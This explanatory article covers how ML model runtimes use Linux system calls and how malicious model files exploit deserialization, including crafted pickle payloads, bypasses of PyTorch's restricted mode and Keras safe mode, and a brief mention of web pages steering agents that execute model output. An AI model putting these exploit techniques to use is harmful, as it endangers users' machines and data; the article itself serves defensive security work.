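# System calls and operating-system interfaces as an attack surface for machine learning software

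## What is a system call, and why does running a model need any?

A system call is a request from a running program to the kernel, the privileged core of an operating system. The kernel controls the hardware, so a program needs system calls to open a file, obtain more memory, start another program or send data over a network. Software that runs machine learning models makes system calls, often a great many, to read the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) from a file, receive inputs from a disk or a network connection, and store or send the outputs. The model's computation needs few of them, because it is mostly matrix multiplication, which the processor can do without the kernel's help once the numbers are in memory.

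Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, measured this contrast indirectly. They built a security tool that interrupts a model's process at every system call, so the delay it adds rises with the number of calls. The delay grew roughly in line with the size of the model's file during loading, but depended little on the model's size while it was producing outputs, because multiplying larger matrices generates no extra calls. However, they took these timings on a laptop's main processor. Programs use a graphics processor (GPU) through a driver, which they reach by making system calls, so arithmetic and system calls are less separate on the hardware that most large models use.

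Code hidden in a model file can corrupt the model's answers with arithmetic alone, and it can read anything already in its own process's memory. But to read a private key from the disk, send it to another machine or start a program, it has to go through the kernel, where a defender can watch or refuse the request. There are exceptions, such as the hardware side channels mentioned in gVisor's *Security Model*, the documentation of a sandbox for untrusted programs. These channels leak data through physical effects such as timing, and any code running on the machine may be able to exploit them.

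### Processes, descriptors and containers

A processor runs code at different levels of privilege. Kernel code runs at the higher level and can access any device and any part of memory. All other code, including Python and model servers, runs at the lower level, called user space, where the processor blocks such access. A process is a running program with its own memory and an associated user account. To make a system call, the process puts the call's number and arguments in the processor's registers and executes an instruction that switches the processor to kernel code. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns a result. According to Kerrisk's *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (2023), Linux has about 400 system calls, and most programs use only a small subset of them.

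When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, which the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* entry defines as a small nonnegative integer that points to a row in the process's table of open files. Later calls to read or write identify the file by this number instead of its name. The kernel checks permission when the process opens the file, and the descriptor then grants access to it. A child process starts with copies of its parent's descriptors, so one program can pass an open file to another that could not have opened it.

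Linux uses descriptors not only for files on a disk but also for other things, such as network connections and devices. A device file is a file system entry that represents a piece of hardware or its driver. A program opens it like any other file, then uses the descriptor to send device-specific commands through ioctl, a general-purpose system call. Model software controls a GPU largely this way.

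Model servers often run in containers. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, typically with its own file tree, network interfaces and list of processes. These processes still make system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the host, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel.

### From a Python function to the kernel

Most machine learning software has a Python interface, and several layers separate a line of Python such as `open("model.pt", "rb")` from the kernel. According to the documentation of Python's *io* module, this function returns a file object. For a binary file, that object is a buffer around a simpler one, FileIO, which represents the file at the operating-system level. To get a file descriptor, the Python interpreter, itself a C program, calls a C library function also named `open`.

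This C function is a wrapper around the system call. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* entry describes most wrappers as thin, meaning that they copy the arguments into the right registers, make the call and translate any error number that comes back. In the common GNU version of the C library, the `open` wrapper has used a newer system call, `openat`, instead of `open` since version 2.26. Once the wrapper makes the call, the kernel looks up the path and checks whether the account may read the file. If so, it returns a descriptor, which Python wraps in a file object. If not, it returns the error EACCES, which Python raises as a PermissionError.

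Python's `open` and the C library's `open` both belong to an API (application programming interface), the set of functions that a library offers to programmers. `openat` is the system call. API functions and system calls do not match one to one. Python's BytesIO has the same `read` method as a file but keeps its contents in memory, so reading from it needs no file descriptor and no call to the kernel's `read`. Reading a large file to the end may take many such calls. A single system call can also serve different purposes. Digregorio and colleagues had to inspect the arguments of `mmap` to tell whether a process was obtaining memory or gaining access to a file, and the flags of `clone` to tell whether it was creating a thread or a new process.

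A defender who confuses the two levels will leave gaps. A check inside Python's `open` doesn't cover compiled code that calls the C library directly. A filter that refuses only the `open` system call misses every program whose library uses `openat` instead. Kerrisk's example filter, written with a Linux mechanism called seccomp, tests for both calls.

Linux is the main case here because most model servers run it. Frameworks also favour it. TensorFlow, for example, has had no native GPU support on Windows since version 2.10, as Digregorio and colleagues point out. Windows has close equivalents to the Linux calls. Programs call documented functions such as CreateFile, a system library named ntdll.dll makes the actual system call, and the program gets back a handle, which serves the same purpose as a descriptor. On macOS the C function is again `open`. It follows POSIX, a standard for Unix-like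 systems. The *open(3p)* entry in the POSIX Programmer's Manual defines the function by its effect, which is to connect a file with a descriptor, so each system can implement it with any kernel call. Linux containers on a Windows or Mac computer normally run inside a virtual machine with a Linux kernel, so most of what follows applies there too.

### The software around a model

People store and share a trained model as a model artifact, a file or set of files with an extension such as .pt, .keras or .h5. Some artifacts hold only weights. Others hold a description of the whole model, which in some formats can include code. A framework is a library, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras, that rebuilds the model's objects in memory from this description, a step called deserialization, and then runs the model. The model runtime is the process that contains the framework, the loaded model and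 their supporting libraries. An artifact on disk does nothing until a framework reads it, so it is the runtime that makes system calls.

Digregorio and colleagues divide the use of a model into three phases. In loading, the framework reads the artifact from storage and reconstructs the model. In inference, the model processes inputs and produces outputs while its weights stay fixed. In training, the framework changes the weights in response to data. Each phase needs different things from the kernel. Loading involves many file reads, whereas inference on a loaded model may need little more than to receive inputs and return results. Training usually involves reading a dataset repeatedly and saving copies of the model as it improves. A system call that is routine in one phase can therefore be unusual in another, as traces of real frameworks show.

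### Ambient authority

Suppose a researcher downloads a model and loads it from her own account. The framework needs to read only the downloaded model and its own library files, but the kernel decides what the process may open based on the account it runs under. Any code that runs during loading can therefore read whatever she can read, including unpublished data, other projects, and the private key she uses to log in to the laboratory's servers. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for permissions that a process has because of its account, whether or not its task needs them.

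The opposing principle is least privilege, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as restricting applications to the resources they need to function. The paper gives the example of phones, where an app declares its permissions in advance and the user grants them. A Python process on a Linux workstation instead receives all the permissions of the account it runs under, without declaring which ones it needs.

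AI agents running in the cloud tend to inherit more than files from their surroundings. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists access keys in environment variables, the right to run commands, and network routes to internal services, among other things. An access key is difficult for a defender because the local kernel does not govern its use. A container with almost no files may hold a key to a company's entire storage, and a process can read its own environment variables from memory with no system call. The kernel can intervene only when the process connects to the network to use the key or send it away.

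In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy called the underlying problem the confused deputy, a program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep the two authorities separate. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever document the agent last retrieved. A model loader fits almost as well, since it follows instructions from a stranger's file with the researcher's authority. Hardy's remedy was for the caller to pass a reference that both names an object and carries permission to use it. An open file descriptor is close to such a reference, but a framework usually receives a path and opens it with the full authority of the account it runs under.

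### Misusing permitted calls and exploiting the kernel

One attack that Digregorio and colleagues tested reads a private key from the victim's disk and sends it to a remote server. This is permitted-call misuse, because the process is allowed to open the file and make the connection, and the kernel carries out both requests correctly. Kernel exploitation instead does harm by using a system call to trigger a defect in the kernel or a driver, so that the kernel does something its rules forbid.

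Two Linux flaws from 2026 let an unprivileged process become root, the account with full control of the machine. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes a fault in the kernel's cryptographic code that let any local user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file that user could read, and so become root. Im's team got the same short script to work on all four distributions it tried, and estimated that essentially every distribution since 2017 was exposed. The attack also worked across containers, because all the containers on a host share those in-memory copies. Jaeyoung Chung of Seoul National University described the other flaw, Bad Epoll, in an account that Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*. It affects kernels from version 6.4 that lack the fix. The defect is in epoll, which network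 servers depend on. SecurityWeek explains that epoll keeps a list of the descriptors that are ready, so a program doesn't have to check many of them one by one.

A defence against one of these kinds of harm may not prevent the other. Patching both flaws would not make the key any harder to steal, because that attack doesn't rely on a defect. gVisor puts its own implementation of the system calls between a program and the host's kernel, which greatly reduces the program's chances of reaching a kernel bug. But a program inside gVisor can still read the files in its container and make network connections, as most software must, so it can steal the key if the key is among those files.

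Conversely, an operator can prevent the theft by taking the key out of the container and blocking connections to unknown addresses, but neither step removes Bad Epoll, because a process can trigger it without any valuable file or outside connection. Blocking particular system calls can help against both theft and kernel bugs, but only where the workload doesn't need those calls. Im's stopgap for Copy Fail was to block the creation of the cryptographic sockets that an attacker uses to reach the fault, and a model runtime has little obvious use for those sockets. Bad Epoll has no such stopgap, because nobody can switch epoll off. Chung reports that code inside the Chrome browser's sandbox can trigger Bad Epoll, even though the sandbox blocks almost every other kernel bug.

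An attacker would probably rather misuse permitted calls than exploit the kernel. Misusing permitted calls requires no rare bug and still works after every kernel update, and a researcher's account often already has access to what the attacker wants. Exploiting the kernel becomes worthwhile when the account has access to little, or when the target is another customer's container on the same machine.

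### Where unwanted calls come from

A model file may itself be malicious. Digregorio and colleagues ran their tool on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and it flagged 23. They inspected these by hand and found that all 23, about one file in 3,400, were malicious. The files' behaviour ranged from running operating-system commands to opening a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The rate is only a rough guide to how common such files are, because the sample covered only PyTorch and Keras files from repositories updated in 2025, excluded files that needed extra libraries, and was tested for loading but not inference.

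An attacker who takes over a runtime can use it to make hostile system calls, even if neither the runtime nor the model artifact it loads is malicious. A model server accepts text, images and network messages from strangers, and a defect in the code that parses them can let an attacker run code inside the process with all of its privileges. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes the same structure in agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw. Input passes through a series of components, including a parser, a memory writer and a network client, which all run with the full privileges of the user who started the program and have no internal boundary between them to contain a fault.

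The remaining source is the model's own output. Many agents execute model-generated text as commands, for instance in bash, the standard Linux command line. The output then determines the system calls, and somebody may have written a web page or document to steer that output. An `openat` call that began this way looks the same to the kernel as one from a malicious artifact or a hijacked server. But scanning the artifact or auditing the parser would have found nothing wrong, because this route needs neither a bad file nor a defect.

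## Which operating-system interfaces does a model runtime use?

One line of Python, `torch.load("model.pt")`, can produce thousands of system calls. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) attribute these calls to the framework's own code, third-party packages, the dynamic linker (which attaches compiled libraries to a process), and the set-up of CUDA, the software through which programs use NVIDIA's GPUs. All of the calls reach the kernel from the same process, so a raw trace is hard to read. The trace is easier to read if one follows the run from the beginning and asks what the software needs at each step.

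### Importing the libraries

A program imports its libraries, with lines such as `import torch`, before it opens any model file. *The Import Tax* (Pittala, 2026) describes how, for each import, Python searches a list of directories for the module, reads its source code or a cached compiled version, and runs the code. Python uses the system calls `newfstatat` to check whether a file exists, `openat` to open it and `read` to read its contents. On first use, Python also writes the compiled version to disk, so even an import can create files.

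The module's own code may read configuration files, import other modules or load compiled libraries. To load a compiled library, the dynamic linker calls `mmap`, which makes a file's contents appear in the process's memory, and requests that part of that memory be executable. It then makes other parts read-only by calling `mprotect`, which changes whether a process may read, write or execute a region of memory.

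It is normal for many of these look-ups to fail. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) includes a trace of Python starting up, in which the process looks for the compression library libz in several wrong directories before finding it. On a large enough machine, the look-ups themselves become a burden. According to *Aurora* (2025), which describes a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, a plain `import torch` across the machine's nodes can overwhelm the servers that keep track of files.

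Imports also make networking calls, which are harder for a defender to handle. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, traced the loading of 12,973 model files and looked for a few suspicious calls, including `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication. Their tracer flagged 86 files, of which 72 were harmless. In all 72, the process had created a socket, used `bind` to attach it to ::1, the address by which a machine refers to itself, and closed it at once. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, show similar `socket` and `bind` calls in the trace of another harmless PyTorch model. Digregorio and colleagues traced one such `socket` call to urllib, a Python networking library loaded through a dependency of Hugging Face's client library. The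 call is probably there to check whether the machine supports IPv6, the newer internet addressing scheme. It sends nothing outside the machine, but a rule that forbids creating sockets while loading a model would flag these harmless models.

Libraries also read files such as `/proc/cpuinfo` to learn about the hardware. The kernel generates this file's text, a description of the processor, when a program reads it, rather than storing it on disk. A numerical library uses the description to pick the fastest instructions. Ali and Case point out that an intruder surveying the machine reads the same file.

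### Reading the artifact

PyTorch's `torch.save` writes an uncompressed ZIP archive. An entry named `data.pkl` describes the stored objects, and numbered entries in a `data` folder hold the weights. The trace below is a simplified illustration of loading such a file on a CPU. The file contains a single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. Each line shows a call, its arguments and, after the equals sign, the value the kernel returns.

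```
 1  openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/small.pt", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 3
 2  fstat(3, {st_mode=S_IFREG|0644, st_size=4196112, ...}) = 0
 3  read(3, "PK\3\4"..., 4096) = 4096
 4  lseek(3, 4192016, SEEK_SET) = 4192016
 5  read(3, ..., 4096) = 4096
 6  lseek(3, 0, SEEK_SET) = 0
 7  read(3, ..., 4096) = 4096
 8  mmap(NULL, 4198400, PROT_READ|PROT_WRITE,
         MAP_PRIVATE|MAP_ANONYMOUS, -1, 0) = 0x7f3a5c000000
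 9  lseek(3, 1024, SEEK_SET) = 1024
10  read(3, ..., 4194304) = 4194304
11  close(3) = 0
```

- **Line 1** opens the file for reading only. The kernel returns descriptor 3, because 0, 1 and 2 already stand for the process's standard input, output and error streams.
- **Line 2** asks what sort of file this is and how large. The answer is a regular file of about 4 megabytes.
- **Line 3** reads the first block. PyTorch's loader wants only the first four bytes, to check that they match the signature of a ZIP archive, but Python's buffer fetches 4,096 at a time.
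- **Lines 4 and 5** jump to the last block of the file and read it, because a ZIP archive keeps its index at the end.
- **Lines 6 and 7** go back to the start and read `data.pkl`, which tells the loader what matrices to expect and in what shape.
- **Line 8** obtains memory for the matrix. MAP_ANONYMOUS means that no file lies behind this memory, and the two PROT flags allow the process to read and write it but not to execute it.
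- **Lines 9 and 10** jump to the matrix and copy it in. It has 1,048,576 numbers of four bytes each, hence 4,194,304 bytes.
- **Line 11** gives the descriptor back.

The process opens one file, changes nothing on the disk, starts no program and makes no network connections. A larger model mostly repeats lines 8 to 10 more times. The risky step comes after line 7, when the loader interprets `data.pkl`. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted mode, `weights_only`, for this step by default. In the older mode, the file can make the process run arbitrary code, and any system call could then appear between lines 7 and 8.

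Other loaders make far fewer system calls. *DeepServe* (2025) explains that the safetensors format stores weights in contiguous blocks, so a program can map the file into memory and let the kernel fetch each part when the program first accesses it. That first access causes a page fault, in which the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the kernel without a system call. Loading many gigabytes may then involve only one `openat`, one `mmap` and hardly any reads. *MemVanta* (2026) describes a runtime that does this with GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, so that a model can be larger than the memory set aside for it.

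Speed is one reason to expect more mapping. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Ingestion Tax*, found that ordinary framework loaders copy weights into the framework's own memory even on machines whose GPU could read the mapped file directly. Avoiding the copy, together with other changes to the loader, cut the wait for the first word of output by a factor of 6.4 for one 65-gigabyte model. Several processes could also share one mapped copy. When a loader maps the file, a monitor can't rely on `read` calls to track loading. The `openat` call still names the file, but no later system call records which parts of it the process used. Digregorio and colleagues found that loading calls grow with file size, which holds for loaders that copy but should not carry over to those that map.

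### Preparing the GPU and compiling code for it

The framework sets up the GPU with `ioctl` calls to its driver. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (Bommarito, 2026) describes each request as a numeric command code and a buffer of arguments, whose meaning only the driver defines. Linux drivers define thousands of these codes, so a trace that records only the name `ioctl` shows very little about what a process did, far less than one that records an `openat` call with its path. After set-up, much of the GPU's work no longer involves `ioctl`. The process writes commands to memory that the GPU reads, then signals through a "doorbell", the mechanism intercepted in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026).

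The small programs that run on a GPU are also called kernels, but they are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Frameworks ship with many GPU kernels and can also generate new ones for a particular model while it runs, which is called just-in-time compilation. PyTorch does this with `torch.compile`, which *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) credits with largely closing the speed gap to TensorFlow's compiled graphs.

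Compilation makes a model runtime behave in ways that security tools usually associate with malware, such as starting other programs. When `torch.compile` targets a CPU, it normally writes C++ source code to a temporary folder, starts a compiler such as g++ and loads the result as a library. In a trace, this appears as `clone`, which creates a process, `execve`, which replaces the program running in that process with another, and then `mmap`, which maps the newly written library into memory with permission to execute it.

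A model runtime may also make memory executable. Some compilers write machine instructions directly into memory instead of a file, then call `mprotect` so that the processor can run them. Injected attack code often takes the same two steps. Digregorio and colleagues found that harmless TensorFlow models call `mprotect` during inference, and allowed the call. That alone doesn't show that TensorFlow was compiling anything, since programs also use `mprotect` for other purposes, such as placing an inaccessible guard page next to a new thread's stack.

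### Serving requests

A server that answers requests calls `socket`, `bind` and `listen` once to open its listening socket. It then repeatedly waits for a connection, accepts it with `accept4`, receives the input with `recvfrom`, computes a result, and replies with `sendto`. The framework may split the computation across several threads, which it creates with `clone` and usually keeps in a pool for reuse. Once its model is loaded, the server rarely needs to open new files other than logs, and even more rarely needs to start programs, unless it compiles code on the first request or loads models on demand. Operators can avoid this later activity by compiling the code and loading the models before the server accepts traffic.

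### Reading training data and saving checkpoints

Training makes the widest use of the operating system. PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025) describes the `num_workers` option of DataLoader, the component that reads datasets. At the default of zero, the main process reads the data. With a larger number, DataLoader starts that many worker processes to prepare data in parallel. The method with the least overhead is forking, in which `clone` copies the current process. However, CUDA does not support forking, so workers that need the GPU must be started another way. The other methods call `execve` to start a fresh Python interpreter. A policy against starting programs would therefore break some training jobs but not others, depending on a setting that whoever wrote the policy may never have seen.

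Morris, Mistreanu and Louie (2026), in *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench*, measured how much of this activity can be recorded from inside Python. They ran six training workloads on a cluster node with one GPU. Three fine-tuned existing models, namely an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model, a vision transformer (an image classifier) and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two trained small networks, one ordinary and one spiking, which imitates the pulses of nerve cells. The sixth taught a program to play the video game *Space Invaders*. They recorded each run at two levels. Inside Python, they replaced functions such as `open`, `torch.save` and `torch.load` with logging versions. Outside Python, they used strace, a standard Linux tool, to record system calls, including those made by every worker process.

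For the vision transformer, the Python log contained about 13 operations, while strace recorded about 12 million system calls. These included about 6 million `read` calls and 4 million `lseek` calls, which move the current position in a file. Nearly all the system calls came from workers reading a set of 118,000 photographs ten times, so each photograph required around ten calls per pass. The two counts measure different things, since one `torch.save` is a single operation in Python even when it writes gigabytes. But most of the gap arose because the Python log didn't cover the workers. Anyone who monitors training from inside the main Python process would miss whatever a worker does, including hostile activity.

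The number of system calls is only loosely related to the amount of data. The small ordinary network trained on a table of about 3 megabytes but made more than a million calls. The game-playing program, which generates its own training data in memory, made very few. These totals are too low because strace was set to record only file-related calls, leaving out sockets, `ioctl` and process creation.

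Across the six runs, Morris and colleagues also counted about 100,000 files that existed for only milliseconds. They attribute these to PyTorch's internal temporary files and to the way the language-model job saved checkpoints, copies of the model that let training resume after a crash. The job wrote each checkpoint to a file ending in `.tmp` and then renamed it, so that a crash during the write could not leave a damaged file under the final name. Checkpoints can't explain most of the 100,000, though, because the Python log shows only 65 distinct files written while saving them. Some may come from shared memory, since PyTorch's workers can pass data to the main process through files that they delete immediately. Training jobs ordinarily create, rename and delete files very quickly, and so does ransomware.

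Some checkpoint software avoids familiar calls such as `write`. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) measures checkpoint writing through liburing, a library for Linux's io_uring interface. A program using io_uring places a batch of requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, and can submit them all with a single call. A monitor that checks only for `write` calls would miss the data going to disk.

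### The inventory

The table lists these interfaces. Its last column is based mostly on the attack sequences that Ali and Case compiled from known malicious models and documented techniques.

| Interface | Legitimate reason | Phase in which it is needed | What an abuser would want it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openat`, `read`, `newfstatat` | Find and read libraries, artifacts and datasets | Import, loading, training | Reading private keys, access tokens and browser data |
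| `write`, `rename`, `unlink` | Cache compiled code, save checkpoints, handle temporary files | Import, compilation, training | Adding a login key, planting a startup script, encrypting or deleting files |
| `mmap` | Map weights and compiled libraries, obtain memory | All | Bringing hostile code into the process |
| `mprotect` | Protect library memory, make compiled code executable | Import, compilation, inference | Running injected machine code |
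| `clone` | Create threads and data-loading workers | All | Keeping a backdoor running while the model appears to load normally |
| `execve` | Query the system, start a compiler or a fresh worker | Loading, compilation, training | Starting a shell or a cryptocurrency miner |
| `socket`, `bind`, `listen` | Test for IPv6, accept requests | Import, serving | Waiting for an attacker to connect |
| `connect`, `sendto` | Download models, coordinate training across machines | Before loading, training | Sending stolen data away, opening a reverse shell |
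| `ioctl` | Control the GPU, query a terminal | GPU set-up, inference, training | Triggering a defect in a driver |
| io_uring calls | Write large checkpoints quickly | Training | Reaching files or the network without the calls that a monitor expects |
| Reads of `/proc` and `/sys` | Detect the processor and available memory | Import, loading, inference | Surveying the machine before an attack |

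Every row in the table has a legitimate use, so a list of forbidden call names would either break some workloads or stop few attacks. The useful information is which file, program or address a call involves and the phase in which it occurs.

### How millions of calls reduce to 27 entries

Digregorio and colleagues based their allowlists on that information. They first generated 600 harmless artifacts, 100 in each of six categories: self-contained PyTorch models, PyTorch weights for custom classes, weights for the image library Torchvision, Keras models in the newer `.keras` format, Keras models in the older `.h5` format, and TensorFlow models. They then added about 1,000 models from Hugging Face to cover parts of the frameworks that the generated files might not reach.

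The team ran every artifact under its tracing tool, one lifecycle phase at a time. The tool translated each system call into an action with its relevant details, such as "read a file in the model's folder". Before adding a new action to the list, an analyst checked whether an untrusted model could abuse the entry as written. If so, the entry had to be narrowed, for example by naming single files instead of a directory. The analyst also checked whether the action belonged to the phase or came from a library setting itself up on first use. If it came from library set-up, the team moved that set-up to before the tracing began, making about 20 such adjustments in total. Checking one action took between 10 minutes and 3 hours.

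The result was five lists, for loading and inference in PyTorch, loading and inference in Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Each has between 4 and 21 entries, and because the lists overlap there are only 27 distinct entries in all. The simplified version of the PyTorch loading list in the paper's appendix fits on six lines:

- read files in the Python installation
- read files in the model's folder
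- write to PyTorch's own temporary loading paths
- use standard output and standard error as devices
- change the process's own local state
- ask for the time

The Keras and TensorFlow lists contain some odder entries. Both let the process start one external program, `uname`, which reports the type of system, from any of four paths. Four are probably necessary because the caller tries each directory on its search path in turn, so a harmless run can include several failed attempts to start a program. TensorFlow inference is also allowed to read `/proc/cpuinfo` and a few similar files about processor speed and memory policy. Both frameworks are allowed to read `/etc/ld.so.preload`, which names libraries that the dynamic linker adds to every program it starts. Writing to that file is a known way to plant code across a whole machine, and no list allows it, even though reading and writing begin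 with the same call, `openat`.

A few entries are enough because each one covers a kind of action, however often it happens. `read`, `pread64` and `readv` are different system calls, but all three read files, and one entry for the Python installation can cover a thousand library files inside it. Similarly, the vision transformer's 10 million `read` and `lseek` calls would need roughly one entry, "read files in the dataset's folder". Stealing a private key takes only a few calls, but no entry covers the key's path. Models also share almost all of this behaviour, because the framework makes the calls and the artifact mainly determines how many. The lists needed no changes between two versions of PyTorch or between two versions of Keras.

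The number 27 depends on what the team left out. Tracing started after imports and GPU checks, so it excluded the network probe and most of the hardware queries. None of the five lists covers training, where a policy would have to allow worker processes, dataset folders and a place to write checkpoints. The device entry quoted above permits only standard output and standard error, so loading weights directly onto a GPU would require more entries for `ioctl`. Those entries are much harder to write than a file path because of the thousands of driver-defined codes Bommarito describes. The entry for the model's folder covers everything in that folder, so if a researcher loads a model from her downloads directory, the list lets it read everything else she has downloaded there.

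## How can a model file cause system calls its user did not intend?

Loading a model can cause system calls the user did not intend in three ways. First, some formats let a file choose which functions the loader calls, which is why interpreting `data.pkl` was the risky step when PyTorch loaded `small.pt` in the trace above. Second, a file that holds only numbers may come from a repository that also contains Python code, or a setting that names code stored elsewhere, which the loader may then run. Third, a malformed file can trigger a memory error in the compiled code that parses it.

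### Pickle files contain instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions, which the interpreter carries out in order while keeping intermediate results on a stack. These are the instructions, in simplified form, for a dictionary that holds one matrix under the name "weight":

```
1  GLOBAL      collections OrderedDict
2  EMPTY_TUPLE
3  REDUCE
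4  BINUNICODE  "weight"
5  GLOBAL      torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2
6  ...         (location of the numbers, shape, layout)
7  REDUCE
8  SETITEM
9  STOP
```

GLOBAL names a module and a function or class inside it. The unpickler, the part of Python that reads these files, imports the module if necessary and puts the function or class on the stack. REDUCE calls it with the arguments that follow. Lines 1 to 3 therefore create an empty dictionary, lines 5 to 7 call a PyTorch function that rebuilds the matrix, and line 8 puts the matrix in the dictionary.

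The names in lines 1 and 5 are text in the file, and the ordinary unpickler accepts any name it can import. Python's standard library includes functions that run shell commands. If a file names one of them and supplies a command as the argument, REDUCE makes the process call `clone` and `execve` before `torch.load` returns. GLOBAL can also cause system calls, because importing a module opens files and runs the module's code.

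An attacker can have Python generate these instructions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points to `__reduce__`, a method that Python calls when it saves an object. The method returns a function and the arguments for rebuilding the object. An attacker writes a class whose `__reduce__` returns a function of their choice, then saves an object of that class. The victim doesn't need a copy of the class, because the file contains only the function's name and the arguments.

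### PyTorch's restricted mode and CVE-2025-32434

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode keeps the pickle format but uses a restricted unpickler. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this unpickler can't import anything while reading a file, and it calls only the functions needed to rebuild tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a weight matrix) and some basic types. Comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* list the permitted names, which include `OrderedDict` and the `_rebuild` functions. The example above would load, but a file that named a shell function would produce an error.

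Some legitimate files also fail to load. When PyTorch made the mode its default, a developer posting as mikaylagawarecki warned in *BC-Breaking Change* that files containing a whole model object would no longer load, and that users would have to approve some other types one by one. The error message says that users can approve the named class or turn the restriction off, but only if they trust the file. Users who keep the restriction and store only weights still need Python code that defines the model. If that code comes from the same stranger as the weights, the risk moves from the weights file to the code.

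In the conference talk *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) described how they broke PyTorch's restricted mode (`weights_only=True`), which nobody had challenged for years. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, as critical and lists every version before 2.6.0 as open to remote code execution even in this mode, but it doesn't identify the kind of file that triggers the flaw.

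Other accounts differ on what triggers the flaw. Zhou and Song, who discovered it, found that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript archives in restricted mode. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program, and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* shows that its archives contain source files alongside pickled data. Alexander Lent, commenting on a Fedora bug report opened by Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, instead blamed an old tar-based format that PyTorch could read only with the unrestricted unpickler.

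Both accounts are consistent with the source code of PyTorch 2.6.0, which rejects TorchScript archives and old tar files whenever `weights_only` is on. The advisory links to the code change that Lent described, so the tar check is part of the official fix. In both accounts, the flaw was outside the restricted unpickler. `torch.load` inspects a file's contents to decide how to read it, and it read some files with code that the restriction didn't cover.

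The accounts agree that the flaw let an attacker run code. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a second-hand summary of the discoverers' talk, adds that two built-in TorchScript operations could write and read files. An attacker can usually run code by writing a file where another program will execute it.

Other software had relied on the restricted mode. The developers of vLLM, a widely used model server, had tried to fix an earlier flaw by setting `weights_only=True`. They later acknowledged in an advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

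### Keras safe mode

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive whose main entry, `config.json`, describes the model's layers. JSON can hold only text, numbers and simple structures, but Keras must turn the names in the description into Python objects, as GLOBAL does in a pickle file. The format also allows Lambda layers, which can contain compiled Python code. Keras's safe mode, on by default, refuses to load these layers.

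Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested this protection by studying the loader's source code. The first vulnerability they found, CVE-2025-1550, did not require a Lambda layer. The description could name any Python module and function in place of a layer. Keras imported the module and, if the name belonged to a function, made no further checks. It then called the function while connecting the layers, with arguments taken from the file. A file could therefore make Keras start another program during loading, even with safe mode on. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by limiting imports to a short list of trusted modules, most of them its own.

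The team then attacked using only Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of carrying code, and one internal Keras function turns safe mode off. A crafted model called that function, then used other Keras functions to load a second model without protection (CVE-2025-9906). A related flaw, CVE-2025-8747, let a model download files, and Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog reported it independently. The Keras developers responded by allowing files to refer only to objects designed for saving and by blocking several internal functions.

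An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-9905 just by using the older `.h5` format. Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` for these files but ignored it without a warning, so a Lambda layer could run any code it contained. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. The Keras team disagreed and extended safe mode to `.h5` files in version 3.11.3.

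Digregorio and colleagues also found three flaws in Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library. Before loading a file, Skops shows the user a list of unfamiliar types to approve. In one flaw, Skops combined two fields in the file to form the name it checked, but used only one of them to choose the function, so the user could approve a harmless-looking name while Skops called a different function.

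The team uploaded its six exploits to Hugging Face, with permission, to test whether the site's scanners would detect them. The site labelled three "Unsafe". It labelled two of the Skops exploits "Safe", although no scanner supported the format, and gave one Keras exploit no final label because a scan never finished. It also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe", although the model's Lambda layer did nothing. One scanner relied on file extensions, so it detected a malicious pickle named `.pkl` but not the same file named `.keras`.

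### Code that arrives with the weights

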